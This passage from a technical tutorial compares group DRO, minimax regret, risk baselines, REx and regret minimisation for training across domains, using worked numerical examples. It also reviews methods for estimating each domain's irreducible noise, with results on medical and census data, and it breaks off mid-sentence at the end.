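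The noisy domain does more harm when both domains must share a prediction. Agarwal and Zhang consider one domain where the target is always 0.1 and another where it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A constant prediction $c$ has these squared-error risks:

$$R_1 = (c - 0.1)^2, \qquad R_2 = 0.25 + (c - 0.5)^2.$$

The second risk is larger for every $c$ below 0.6125. If the model can output any constant, group DRO chooses 0.5, which minimizes the noisy domain's risk. The first domain's risk is then 0.16, all of it avoidable, but it doesn't affect the choice because the noisy domain's risk is at least 0.25.

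### Subtracting a baseline

Arjovsky and colleagues describe a more general objective with a constant $r_e$, called a baseline, for each domain:

$$\min_f \max_e \left[R_e(f) - r_e\right].$$

When all baselines are zero, this objective is group DRO. A suitable baseline prevents a noisy domain from dominating and also helps to define the goal of generalising to new domains. Arjovsky and colleagues limit label noise to a finite range because the causal predictor's worst risk would otherwise be infinite, but they note that baselines would make this limit unnecessary.

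One possible baseline is the variance of the labels in each domain, $\mathrm{Var}_e(Y)$, which under squared error is the risk of always predicting the domain's average label. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2014), in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, assume that this average is zero, so the baseline is the risk of always predicting zero. The adjusted risk, which is the risk minus the baseline, is the negative of the *explained variance*, the amount by which the model's risk falls below the baseline. Minimising the largest adjusted risk therefore maximises the smallest explained variance across domains.

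They study linear models whose coefficients differ between groups but whose inputs have the same distribution in every group. In one example, there are two independent inputs, each with variance 1. The first has a coefficient of 1 in every group, and the second has a coefficient $\eta$ that is spread evenly from −4 to 6 across groups. A least-squares fit to the pooled data gives both inputs a coefficient of 1. The variance this fit explains in a group is $2\eta$, which ranges from −8 to 12. Where $\eta$ is negative, the fit is worse than always predicting zero. The explained-variance objective instead gives the second input a coefficient of 0, and the explained variance is then 1 in every group.

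This caution comes from using zero as the baseline. Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that their solution is the point closest to zero in the convex hull of the groups' coefficients, with distance measured by the variance of the difference in predictions. If the hull contains zero, the model predicts zero everywhere. *Magging* (2014) writes the same solution as a weighted average of the groups' separate coefficients.

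Meinshausen and Bühlmann also considered subtracting only the noise, which leaves the excess risk when the linear model is correct. In the example, minimising the worst excess risk gives the second input a coefficient of 1, halfway between −4 and 6. The worst excess risk is then 25, compared with 36 for the explained-variance solution. They preferred explained variance because one unusual group can greatly change the coefficient that minimises the worst excess risk. If a rare group had $\eta = 26$, that coefficient would rise from 1 to 11, but the explained-variance solution would stay at 0.

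They tested their method by predicting the Euro–Dollar exchange rate from 60 inputs, using ten years of minute-by-minute prices. Least squares, trained on more than half a million observations, did well at the start of the training period but much worse on the test data. Their estimator, which divided the training data into three consecutive blocks, performed more consistently in training and did better on the test data.

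The pooled ERM model's risks are not useful baselines. With these baselines, that model would have an adjusted risk of zero in every domain. Because it has the lowest average risk, any other model is at least as bad in some domain, so the new objective can't improve on it. A useful baseline must come from another source, such as a separate model for each domain.

### Minimax regret

Agarwal and Zhang use each domain's lowest achievable risk as its baseline. The objective, *minimax regret*, is

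$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F} \max_e \left[R_e(f) - \min_{f' \in \mathcal F} R_e(f')\right].$$

They illustrate it with the two domains above, but allow only two estimates, 0.3 and 0.6. The excess risk is each estimate's risk minus the lower of the two risks in the same domain:

| Estimate | Risk, target always 0.1 | Risk, target 0 or 1 | Excess risk, first domain | Excess risk, second domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
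| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

Group DRO chooses 0.6, which has the lower worst-case risk (0.26, versus 0.29 for 0.3). Minimax regret chooses 0.3, which has the lower worst-case excess risk (0.03, versus 0.21 for 0.6). Choosing 0.6 instead of 0.3 lowers the risk in the noisy domain by 0.03 but raises it in the other domain by 0.21.

The baseline of 0.26 for the second domain consists of 0.25 irreducible noise and a model-class gap of 0.01, which exists because neither estimate equals the true mean of 0.5. The first domain has no noise and a model-class gap of 0.04. Subtracting the Bayes risks instead of the baselines would still favour 0.3, whose worst remaining risk is 0.04, compared with 0.25 for the other estimate. If every constant were available, minimax regret would again choose 0.3, with an excess risk of 0.04 in both domains.

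Agarwal and Zhang also give an example where group DRO makes what they call the arguably better choice. Here are the numbers with their small quantity $\epsilon$ set to 0.01:

| Model | Risk, domain 1 | Risk, domain 2 | Excess risk, domain 1 | Excess risk, domain 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| $f_2$ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $f_3$ | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0 |

Minimax regret chooses $f_2$ because its worst excess risk is 0.50 rather than 0.51. This choice lowers the risk in domain 1 by 0.01 but raises it in domain 2 by 0.5. Group DRO chooses $f_3$.

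The problem comes from $f_1$, which neither method selects. Without it, the lowest achievable risk in domain 1 would be 0.5 instead of 0, and the worst excess risk would be 0.5 for $f_2$ and 0.01 for $f_3$. Minimax regret would then select $f_3$ too. A specialised model can therefore change the choice between two others by lowering the best achievable risk in one domain to a level that no generally useful model can reach. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that this may happen in practice when the best models differ greatly between domains, possibly because of overfitting.

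When one model is nearly the best in every domain, minimax regret has a stronger guarantee. Agarwal and Zhang prove that the learned model's excess risk in every domain is at most the best possible worst-case excess risk plus an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of examples. For squared error and a convex class of models, the error shrinks as $1/n$. Group DRO's worst risk can't in general approach its best value that quickly, because an estimate of one model's risk varies more than an estimate of the difference between two models' risks on the same data.

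They compare the two guarantees for normal distributions that share a mean but have different variances. Their bound on minimax regret's risk in a domain includes only that domain's variance, while their bound for group DRO includes the largest variance of any domain. These are upper bounds, however, and with unlimited data both methods would find the shared mean.

Group DRO and minimax regret can perform differently when data is limited. Suppose two domains have variances of 1 and 100, with 100 examples from each. The noisy domain will almost always have the higher risk, so group DRO estimates the mean from that domain alone, with a standard error of 1. Minimax regret takes the midpoint of the two sample means, which has a standard error of about 0.5. Using only the quieter domain would reduce it to 0.1. Subtracting the minimum risk removes the noise from the comparison but doesn't account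 for how unreliable the noisy domain's estimate is.

### Finding the minimum risks during training

Minimax regret requires each domain's lowest achievable risk, which nobody knows in advance. Agarwal and Zhang first fit a separate model to each domain's data and use its training risk as the baseline. Their algorithm then starts with equal weights on the domains. It repeatedly fits a shared model to the weighted data and increases each domain's weight exponentially with the model's excess risk there. The final predictor uses one of these shared models, chosen at random.

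Each repetition requires a full training run, and their analysis suggests about $n^2$ repetitions. This is impractical for large models, so later researchers looked for algorithms that require less computation.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, give two methods for minimizing worst-case excess risk. The simpler one trains a model for each domain, estimates each model's risk on fresh examples, and then trains a shared model with those estimates as fixed baselines. With $m$ domains and $T$ examples per domain in each of the three stages, it uses $3mT$ examples. The number of examples it needs grows with the number of domains and the desired accuracy at nearly the same rate as for ordinary group DRO.

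Their other algorithm trains the shared model and the $m$ separate models at the same time. At each step it draws a new example from every domain and compares the shared model's loss with that of the domain's own model. It uses the difference to update the domain weights. Early in training, the separate models are still poor, so the algorithm underestimates the excess risks. This bias shrinks as the separate models improve, and the analysis shows that it barely slows the overall convergence. Users can stop this version at any time, whereas the staged version needs a fixed number of steps.

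*Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (Yu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) also estimates the minimum risks before training the shared model, but works with a fixed dataset. For $m$ domains with an average of $\bar n$ examples each and a target error of $\varepsilon$, the computation required grows roughly as $m\sqrt{\bar n}/\varepsilon$, compared with $m\bar n/\varepsilon^2$ for Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm. With 10,000 examples per domain and an error of 0.01, the new algorithm would need about 10,000 times less computation, ignoring constants and logarithms. However, the guarantees for both these newer approaches assume convex risks, and the risks of neural networks are usually not convex in their parameters.

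Zhang and colleagues propose minimising the average of the $k$ highest risks, an alternative to group DRO that needs no baselines. Setting $k = 1$ gives group DRO, and setting $k$ to the number of domains gives the average risk. Each of the $k$ worst domains gets a weight of $1/k$, so a single noisy domain can't get all the weight when $k > 1$.

Suppose a model must output one constant for three domains. Targets are always 0 in the first and always 1 in the second. In the third, they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 4. Group DRO outputs 0, because the third domain always has the highest risk. With $k = 2$ the output is 0.5, the same as under minimax regret. If a fourth domain like the third were added, those two would fill both places and the output would be 0 again. The right $k$ therefore depends on how many domains are noisy. The same limit on weight would also apply to a domain whose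 risk is high because of underfitting.

### Why the label-variance baseline failed for REx

In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues tried to make REx robust to unequal noise by using the label-variance baseline. This works in the numerical example where $X_1$ causes the label, $X_2$ is its effect, and only the label noise changes. The causal predictor's risks are 0.5 and 2 and the label variances are 1.5 and 3, so its adjusted risk is −1 in both domains. Any other predictor with equal adjusted risks does worse, so V-REx with an unlimited penalty would now choose the causal predictor instead of the anti-causal one.

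This works only because the variance of $X_1$ is the same in both domains. The label variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}_e(Y) = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_Y^2,$$

which includes the variation that $X_1$ explains as well as the noise. If $\sigma_1^2$ also changes, the baseline subtracts a different amount of signal in each domain.

Suppose instead that the label noise has variance 1 everywhere, while $X_1$ and $N_2$ both have variance $v$, as in the earlier example where V-REx recovered the causal predictor. The label variance is then $v + 1$:

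| Predictor | Risk, $v=1$ | Risk, $v=4$ | Adjusted risk, $v=1$ | Adjusted risk, $v=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 1 | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| Anti-causal | 1 | 4 | −1 | −1 |

Adjusting for the baseline makes the causal predictor's risks, which were equal across domains, unequal, and it equalizes the anti-causal predictor's risks, which were not. More generally, the adjusted risks are equal only when $(1-b_1-b_2)^2 + b_2^2 = 1$. The risk is then $v + (1-b_2)^2$, which is lowest at $b_1 = 0$ and $b_2 = 1$, the anti-causal predictor. The baseline therefore leads V-REx to the wrong answer in a problem it could already solve without one.

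The eight tasks in the REx experiments each have ten causes and ten effects, with 1,000 examples from each of three training domains. They extend a smaller example from Arjovsky and colleagues in which the variances of $X_1$ and the label noise change together, so the variance of $X_1$ probably differs between domains in the larger tasks too.

The table below gives REx's squared coefficient errors for six of the tasks. It leaves out the errors on effects for mixed inputs, which are all zero. The table follows the REx paper's use of the labels "homoskedastic" and "heteroskedastic", which the IRM paper appears to reverse.

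| Noise that varies | Hidden confounder | Inputs | Causes, no baseline | Causes, $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ | Effects, no baseline | Effects, $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects | No | Separate | 0.001 | 0.816 | 0.008 | 1.417 |
| Effects | No | Mixed | 0.007 | 0.919 | – | – |
| Effects | Yes | Separate | 0.004 | 0.915 | 0.004 | 1.113 |
| Effects | Yes | Mixed | 0.002 | 0.937 | – | – |
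| Label | No | Separate | 0.039 | 0.771 | 19.152 | 1.036 |
| Label | No | Mixed | 7.765 | 0.860 | – | – |

In the first four tasks, the baseline made a nearly perfect answer poor. With separate inputs, the errors are consistent with a predictor that ignores the causes and relies on the effects. In the two-input example above, that predictor has a squared error of 1 on both coefficients.

The baseline reduced the largest errors in the last two tasks, but the algebra explains those results less well. If $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_Y^2$ are equal and change together, V-REx with this baseline has two equally good solutions, $b_1 = 0$ and $b_1 = 2$, both with $b_2 = 0$. Neither solution uses the effect, yet the experiment had an error of 1.036 on the effects. The changing variance of $X_1$ therefore explains the first group of tasks well but the second only partly.

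### Removing noise does not bring invariance

Even an exact measure of each domain's difficulty wouldn't make worst-case training find the causal predictor. In the numerical example with unequal label noise, every baseline below leads to $b_1 = 1 - b_2$, but they lead to different values of $b_2$, the weight on the effect. Equal-weight ERM and the causal predictor are included for comparison:

| Method or predictor | $b_2$ | Risk in A | Risk in B | Excess risk in A | Excess risk in B |
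|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline (group DRO) | 0.667 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.167 | 0 |
| ERM | 0.556 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.074 | 0.037 |
| Lowest achievable risk (minimax regret) | 0.529 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ | 0.333 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Causal predictor | 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.167 | 1.333 |

When $b_1 = 1-b_2$, the excess risk is $1.5(b_2 - 1/3)^2$ in A and $3(b_2 - 2/3)^2$ in B. The minimax-regret solution is $b_2 \approx 0.529$, where the two are equal. Group DRO puts all the weight on B, the noisy domain, and so chooses B's best predictor. The label-variance baseline overcorrects and chooses A's best predictor. This happens because $X_2$ carries information about a larger amount of label noise in B, so the model explains more variance there and A becomes the worst domain.

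None of these methods gives $b_2 = 0$, and no other set of baselines would help. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, the solution to worst-case training with baselines is also a stationary point of a weighted average of the training risks, with non-negative weights. Changing the baselines only changes the weights. In this example, every such average has its minimum between $b_2 = 1/3$ and $b_2 = 2/3$. Minimax regret corresponds to a weight of about 59% on A and 41% on B. V-REx can give solutions outside this range because its weights can be negative, which is why it could find the causal predictor with the label-variance baseline when only the label noise changed.

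The problem is that minimax regret compares each predictor with the best predictor for each domain. Those best predictors use $X_2$, so the causal predictor does poorly by comparison in both training domains. But if the variance of $N_2$ rose to 10 in a new domain where the label noise had variance 1, the causal predictor's risk would be 1, compared with 3.02 for the minimax-regret predictor and 4.56 for the group DRO predictor.

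Colored MNIST shows the same weakness even though label noise is equal across its domains. A predictor that uses only colour has no excess error in either training domain, while one that uses only shape has excess errors of 5 and 15 percentage points. Minimax regret therefore selects the colour predictor, which fails in the test domain.

### Regret within a shared representation

Agarwal and Zhang interpret IRM as minimising the pooled risk subject to a limit on each domain's excess risk:

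$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F} R_{\text{pool}}(f) \quad \text{subject to} \quad R_e(f) - \min_{f'\in\mathcal F} R_e(f') \leq \epsilon \ \text{ for every } e.$$

This resembles IRM, but it compares the model with the best model in the whole class, which can use any feature. In the numerical example, no predictor meets a limit below about 0.057. At 0.074 or above, ERM meets the limit and has the lowest pooled risk. The causal predictor meets the limit only when it is at least 1.333, and the objective still chooses ERM there. So this version of IRM can't remove the spurious feature either.

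The original IRM problem instead compares only final layers on the same representation. If the representation contains only $X_1$, the causal predictor has no excess risk by this comparison. Subtracting the lowest risk achievable with that representation still removes the noise, but no longer penalises the model for leaving out $X_2$.

Jin, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2020), in *Enforcing Predictive Invariance across Structured Biomedical Domains*, develop this idea into a method called *regret minimisation* (RGM). For each domain and a given representation $\Phi$, they train two auxiliary final layers: $w_e$ on the domain's own data and $w_{-e}$ on data from all the others. The *predictive regret* is the difference between their losses in that domain:

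$$\mathcal{R}_e(\Phi) = R_e(w_{-e}\circ\Phi) - R_e(w_e\circ\Phi).$$

RGM minimises the model's training loss plus a penalty proportional to the sum of these regrets. The representation is good when a final layer trained elsewhere does as well in a domain as one trained there. For the numerical example, the totals over the two domains are:

| Inputs in the representation | Lowest total risk with one final layer | Total predictive regret |
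|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 1.11 | 0.50 |
| $X_2$ only | 1.38 | 0.15 |
| $X_1$ only | 2.50 | 0 |

Among these three choices, RGM uses both inputs if the penalty weight is below about 0.8, only $X_2$ if it is between 0.8 and 7.6, and only $X_1$ above that. A strong enough penalty therefore leads to the causal predictor even though the label noise in B is four times as large, but a moderate penalty drops the causal input, $X_1$.

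The test is stricter than IRM's because $w_{-e}$ is fitted without the domain on which it is evaluated. Jin and colleagues prove that with two domains, if both methods reach the same lowest loss under their constraints, every representation that is optimal for RGM is also optimal for IRM, but not the reverse. When the inputs reveal which domain an example came from, IRM's constraint allows any representation that keeps all the information about the label, while RGM can reject one that doesn't generalize to a held-out domain.

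RGM can also reject a useful feature because the domains don't overlap. In case U, where $x$ equals the target, every example in domain B has $x = 1$ and target 1. A final layer trained only on domain B could fit these examples perfectly by always outputting 1, which would give it a risk of 1 in domain A. The regret would then be large, even though using $x$ would remove all the loss in both domains. Predictive regret excludes label noise, but it doesn't distinguish a failure to extrapolate from a relationship that changes between domains.

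Regret excludes noise only when each domain has enough data. Jin and colleagues wanted to predict the properties of molecules with unfamiliar scaffolds, the core structures that remain after removing side chains. One toxicity dataset had 1,600 scaffolds, and 75% of them had only one molecule. A flexible final layer can fit one example exactly, including any noise in its label. Its loss, which is the one subtracted, is then zero, so the other final layer's whole loss counts as regret, including the part due to noise.

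For such data, the method keeps a few larger domains and changes each molecule's features in the direction that makes its scaffold harder to recognise. It then also penalises regret on the altered features. On QM9, a dataset of molecular properties, its average absolute error was 41.7, compared with 52.3 for the best competing method. On a protein-stability task, the rank correlation between predicted and measured stability was 0.79, compared with an earlier best of 0.73. These results support the method for unfamiliar molecules and proteins, but the experiments didn't vary the label noise between domains, so they don't show how much of the gain came from removing noise.

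## Estimating the lowest achievable risk in each domain

Developers have to estimate a domain's lowest achievable risk before they can subtract it. They can train a separate model for each domain, extrapolate from how the error falls as they add data, or collect several labels for the same input. Each approach relies on an assumption that the training data can't confirm, and with any of them developers can confuse underfitting and noise, in either direction.

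### Why one label per input is not enough

Suppose a domain has a billion equally likely inputs and a developer has 1,000 examples, so almost certainly no input appears twice. In one version of the domain, a new fair coin toss decides the label each time an input appears. The *Bayes error*, which is the Bayes risk when the loss counts mistakes, is then 50%. In another version, a single fair coin toss for each input fixes its label permanently. The best predictor returns that label every time and makes no mistakes.

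In both versions, the developer sees 1,000 different inputs with random labels, so any estimate of the Bayes error from these examples will be about the same. Since the true values are 50 percentage points apart, the estimate must be wrong by about 25 points or more, on average, in at least one version. Collecting a second label for each input would distinguish them, because the two labels would disagree half the time in the first version and never in the second.

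Real labels rarely depend on the inputs so erratically, and practical estimates rely on this. Chen and colleagues note that no convergence guarantee for a noise estimate is possible without further assumptions about the data. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023), a paper on fair classification, says that researchers usually don't have the best possible classifier, so they often can't measure noise or bias directly in experiments.

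One common assumption is that nearby inputs have similar label probabilities. The nearest other example then serves as a second label. If the probability of one class is $\eta$, two independent labels disagree with probability $2\eta(1-\eta)$, which is always between the Bayes error, $\min(\eta, 1-\eta)$, and twice that value. Chen and colleagues used this idea and two older distance-based methods to put limits on the Bayes error in the census income data from the first section:

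| Method | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 10% to 19% | 4% to 7% |
| Bhattacharyya distance | 0.1% to 4.0% | 0.1% to 2.7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | at most 29% | at most 13% |

All three methods give a higher upper limit on Bayes error for men, which fits the model's higher error rate for men. But the Bhattacharyya method gives men a Bayes error of at most 4%, while the nearest-neighbour method gives at least 10%, so at least one is wrong. These estimates are better evidence of which group has noisier labels than of how much to subtract from each group's error rate.

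### Training a separate model for each domain

The most direct approach is to train a model on one domain's data and measure its loss on held-out data from that domain. Konti and colleagues do this for groups of patients who have taken different medical tests. They call the resulting estimate a *reference* and use it to train one model that minimises the worst excess loss across groups.

They divide each group's training patients into five parts and hold one part out. They use cross-validation within the other four parts to choose among 14 candidate models, then train the chosen model on all four and measure its loss on the held-out part. They repeat this for each part and average the held-out losses to get a raw estimate $\hat R_g$ for group $g$.

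This *nested cross-validation* keeps the choice of a model separate from its final score. If Konti and colleagues had chosen the candidate with the lowest score and used that score as the reference, luck would have made the reference too low. For example, if 14 candidates all had a true loss of 0.50 and their scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the lowest score would average about 0.41.

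They prove that the raw estimate is, on average, no lower than the best loss the candidates could reach. A model can't do better than the best model in its class, on average, when tested on patients it hasn't seen. The raw estimate therefore tends to be too high, which would hide part of a group's excess loss. To guard against this, they subtract a margin $c_g$:

$$\tilde R_g = \max(\hat R_g - c_g,\ 0).$$

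To find a group's margin, Konti and colleagues draw 4,000 random resamples of its held-out losses and average each one. The margin is half the width of the interval that contains the middle fraction $1 - 0.05/G$ of these averages, where $G$ is the number of groups. Smaller groups usually get larger margins because their averages vary more. Konti and colleagues describe the margin as a heuristic rather than a guaranteed bound.

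They also show that the references don't have to be accurate, as long as they are all wrong by the same amount. Let $\delta_g$ be the reference for group $g$ minus its true lowest achievable loss. If every $\delta_g$ is the same, every estimated excess loss shifts equally and the same model remains the best. Otherwise, the chosen model's worst excess loss is higher than the best possible value by at most

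$$\max_g \delta_g - \min_g \delta_g.$$

The proof compares the chosen model with the ideal one. The chosen model's true worst excess loss is at most its estimated value plus $\max_g\delta_g$. The ideal model's estimated value is at most its true value minus $\min_g\delta_g$. Because the chosen model has the lowest estimated value, its true value exceeds the ideal model's by at most $\max_g\delta_g - \min_g\delta_g$.

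Estimates of the minimum risk are likely to have unequal errors in domains of different sizes. For convex risks, Zhang and colleagues prove that the error shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of examples used to train the domain's model and again to test it. At that rate, a domain with a hundredth of the data can have an error ten times as large.

### A small domain that looks noisy

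A linear example shows how a shortage of data can pass for noise. Suppose a label depends linearly on 10 independent, normally distributed inputs, plus noise with variance 1, in both a large domain L and a small domain S. The lowest achievable risk is then 1 in both. With $d$ inputs and $n$ training examples, a least-squares model's average squared error on new examples is

$$1 + \frac{d}{n-d-1}.$$

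Domain L has so much data that its reference is almost exactly 1. Domain S has only 20 examples, so five-fold cross-validation trains each model on 16 of them, and the average held-out error is $1 + 10/5 = 3$, two thirds of which comes from a lack of data.

Suppose developers must choose between two shared models, P and Q. A shared model can do better in S than S's own model because it also learns from L.

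| Model | Risk in L | Risk in S | True excess, L | True excess, S | Estimated excess, L | Estimated excess, S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.3 | 2.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Q | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −1.5 |

Q has the lower worst excess risk, 0.6 against P's 1.5. But with a reference of 3 for domain S, P seems better, at 0.3 against Q's 0.6. The developers would choose P and neglect S, although the model could improve most on S. Group DRO, which doesn't subtract a reference, would correctly choose Q.

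True excess risk can't be negative, so a negative estimate suggests that the domain's reference risk is too high. The reference is too high if a shared model clearly beats it on held-out data.

Konti and colleagues' margin would probably prevent the mistake here. With 20 held-out losses and roughly normal errors, the margin would be about 2.1, which would lower the reference for S to 0.9. But the margin depends on how much the held-out losses vary, not on how far the model is from having enough training data. With 266 inputs and 500 examples in S, the average held-out error would still be 3, but the margin would be only about 0.4, and P would again look better.

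It is safer to include models trained on other domains among the candidates. If Q were a candidate in the example, the reference for S would fall to 1.5 and the developers would choose Q. Seven of Konti and colleagues' 14 candidates are trained on the patients in every group. Another ignores the inputs and predicts the class frequencies, and Konti and colleagues cap the raw estimate at that candidate's held-out loss.

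### References that are too low

Developers make the opposite error when they measure a separate model's loss on its own training data. In the linear example, the average training error is $1 - d/n$, which is 0.5 for 10 inputs and 20 examples. With 20 inputs, the model would fit all 20 labels exactly and the reference would be zero.

The estimated excess risk in S would then be 1 higher than the true value. A shared model with true excess risks of 0.6 in L and 0.2 in S would have estimated values of 0.6 and 1.2, so training would concentrate on S, where there is less room for improvement. If flexible models memorised the labels in every domain, all the references would be zero and the objective would be the same as group DRO.

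### Results with medical data

Konti and colleagues tested their method on three medical datasets. NHANES, the health survey described in the first section, has three groups, defined by how much of the assessment a participant completed. The heart-disease dataset has 920 patients from four hospitals. They divided EMBED's 128,680 breast-exam records into six groups by the X-ray views available, with 65 to 73,040 records per group. The EMBED task is to predict one of four levels of breast density. They also ran each experiment with the features reassigned so that no two groups shared any.

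They compared their method with separate models for each group and with three methods that share information between groups. Reweigh gives rare groups more weight. Flex-MoE and REMIND combine specialised subnetworks, and REMIND also uses group DRO. The table shows the worst group's excess loss, so lower is better:

| Dataset | Features | Excess-loss method | Separate models | Reweigh | Flex-MoE | REMIND |
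|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHANES | Original | 0.280 | 0.317 | 0.327 | 0.318 | 0.282 |
| NHANES | None shared | 0.278 | 0.356 | 0.373 | 0.364 | 0.299 |
| Heart disease | Original | 0.206 | 0.257 | 0.210 | 0.415 | 0.238 |
| Heart disease | None shared | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.178 | 0.183 | 0.185 |
| EMBED | Original | 0.240 | 0.390 | 2.982 | 1.740 | 2.339 |
| EMBED | None shared | 0.219 | 0.323 | 4.152 | 1.498 | 3.465 |

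The excess-loss method had the lowest figure in five of the six rows. On the original NHANES groups, however, a simpler model did better than any method in the table. It used group DRO and only the features that all groups shared, and its worst excess loss was 0.262. The references for these groups ranged only from 0.242 to 0.279, so subtracting them changed little.

The table doesn't isolate the value of the references, because the methods also use different networks. For that, Konti and colleagues trained the same network with different objectives. These versions leave out a part of their method that aligns the groups' internal representations:

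| Dataset, original features | ERM | Group DRO | Worst excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHANES | 0.328 | 0.275 | 0.264 |
| Heart disease | 0.230 | 0.197 | 0.276 |
| EMBED | 2.587 | 0.177 | 0.165 |

Most of the improvement on EMBED came from concentrating on the worst group, which group DRO also does. Subtracting references slightly improved results on two datasets and clearly worsened them on heart disease. On NHANES with no shared features, the full method scored 0.278, and the best version using group DRO scored 0.284. Konti and colleagues report no significance tests for these comparisons.

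Unreliable references may explain the poor results for heart disease. When the hospitals shared no features, the margin lowered the reference for the Swiss hospital, which had 123 patients, from 0.237 to 0.027. The reference for Cleveland, with 303 patients, fell only from 0.624 to 0.570. The gap between these two reductions, about 0.16, is larger than any difference between the methods' scores in this setting. The scores also depend on the references, so a reference that is too low for one hospital makes every method seem to have a large excess loss there.

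The clearest evidence for references comes from simulated patients, for whom Konti and colleagues could calculate the lowest achievable losses. The largest of four groups had 4,000 patients and almost useless tests, so its lowest loss was 1.01, compared with 1.10 for guessing. The smallest had 100 patients and accurate tests, with a lowest loss of 0.15. Group DRO concentrated on the largest group, which ended with an excess loss of 0.02, while the smallest ended with 0.51. Subtracting estimated references reduced the worst excess loss to 0.39.

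Konti and colleagues had chosen the noise levels so that the groups' lowest achievable losses would differ widely. In another simulation, with group sizes from 30 to 20,000, the two objectives gave similar results, 0.67 and 0.65. There, the smallest group also had the highest loss, so group DRO focused on the right group without references.

### Adding data and extending the learning curve

Developers can also measure how a domain's error changes as the training set grows. Chen and colleagues base this test on the split into noise, bias and variance from the first section. With squared error, bias is the squared difference between the best possible prediction and the average prediction of models trained on many random datasets. Variance is how much those models' predictions vary around their average. The expected risk in group $a$ is then $N_a + B_a + V_a$, where $N_a$ is the noise, so two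 groups can have equal risks even if one has noisier labels and the other has a worse-fitting model.

Developers can estimate variance by retraining on random subsets of the data. Noise and bias are harder to separate, but two models tested on the same group have the same noise, so it cancels when developers subtract one model's risk from the other's. If a richer model does better after they allow for variance, the simpler one had more bias. The cancellation is exact for squared error. When the loss counts mistakes, Chen and colleagues' formula multiplies the noise by a factor that depends on the model, so some noise can remain in the difference.

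To predict the effect of more data, they fit a power law to each group's error as a function of the number of training examples $n$:

$$\bar\gamma_a(n) = \alpha_a n^{-\beta_a} + \delta_a.$$

The first term shrinks as $n$ grows, while the intercept $\delta_a$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data, including both the noise and any remaining bias.

In the census data, the model missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men, a gap of 6 percentage points. It wrongly classified 3.3% of lower-earning women and 11.1% of lower-earning men as high earners, a gap of about 8 points. The fitted curves imply that unlimited data would reduce the first gap to about 4 points but leave the second at about 8. More data of the same kind would therefore narrow the first gap but probably not the second.

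Chen and colleagues also predicted ratings from the text of 13,244 book reviews. The mean squared error was 0.224 for books by men and 0.358 for books by women, whose books accounted for only 18% of the reviews. The fitted intercepts were 0.0011 and 0.0013, which suggests that the difference in noise is negligible. But intercepts this low would also mean that the text determines the rating almost perfectly, which is hard to believe and casts doubt on the extrapolation. In a more direct test that supports the same conclusion, Chen and colleagues kept the number of reviews of men's books fixed and trained a linear model on more and more reviews of women's books. Its error on women's books fell well below its error on men's.

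Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients. Among cancer patients, the error rate ranged from 12% to 30% across ethnic groups, and they estimated that a larger training set wouldn't reduce it for some groups. They recommended adding information such as laboratory results and more detailed patient histories.

Extrapolation is risky because very different intercepts can fit the same data. Consider two possible learning curves:

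| Training examples | Curve with intercept 0 | Curve with intercept 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 3,162 | 0.267 | 0.266 |
| 10,000 | 0.238 | 0.238 |
| 100,000 | 0.189 | 0.196 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.150 | 0.166 |

Between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, the curves differ by only about 0.001, less than the sampling error in most experiments. Yet one implies no noise and the other a lowest achievable risk of 0.10. Chen and colleagues saw the same difficulty in simulated data, where curves fitted to smaller samples gave poor estimates of the noise. A learning curve can show that a domain's error is still falling, but is less reliable for predicting where the error will level off.

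A model class that is too weak for a domain can also produce a flat curve, so a flat curve doesn't prove that the remaining error is noise. Suppose the input $x$ is standard normal in two domains, the label is exactly $x$ in one and exactly $x^2$ in the other, and the model must be a straight line. The best line has no error in the first domain. In the second, the best line is the constant 1, with a mean squared error of 2. More data won't reduce that error, and a separate straight-line model for the second domain will have the same error on held-out data, so both tests make the error look like noise. But it comes from the model class, and adding $x^2$ as an input removes it.

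A reference risk of 2 is correct for choosing between straight lines, because no line has a lower risk, but it is misleading when deciding whether to build a better model. Developers have to repeat the test with richer models to distinguish underfitting from irreducible noise, although these models need more data and may do worse in a small domain at first.

### Collecting more labels for the same input

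Repeated labels make it possible to estimate noise without training a model. With squared error, two independent labels per input are enough, because half their average squared difference is an unbiased estimate of the noise. In domain B of case N from the first section, two targets for the same input differ by 1.8 half the time and are equal otherwise, which gives $\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 \times 1.8^2 = 0.81$, the Bayes risk. In case U, which has the same risks as case N, two targets for the same input are always equal, so the estimate is zero.

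Classification error needs more information. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, use *soft labels*, which give the probability $\eta_i$ that example $i$ belongs to one of two classes. The best classifier picks the likelier class, so their estimate of the Bayes error is

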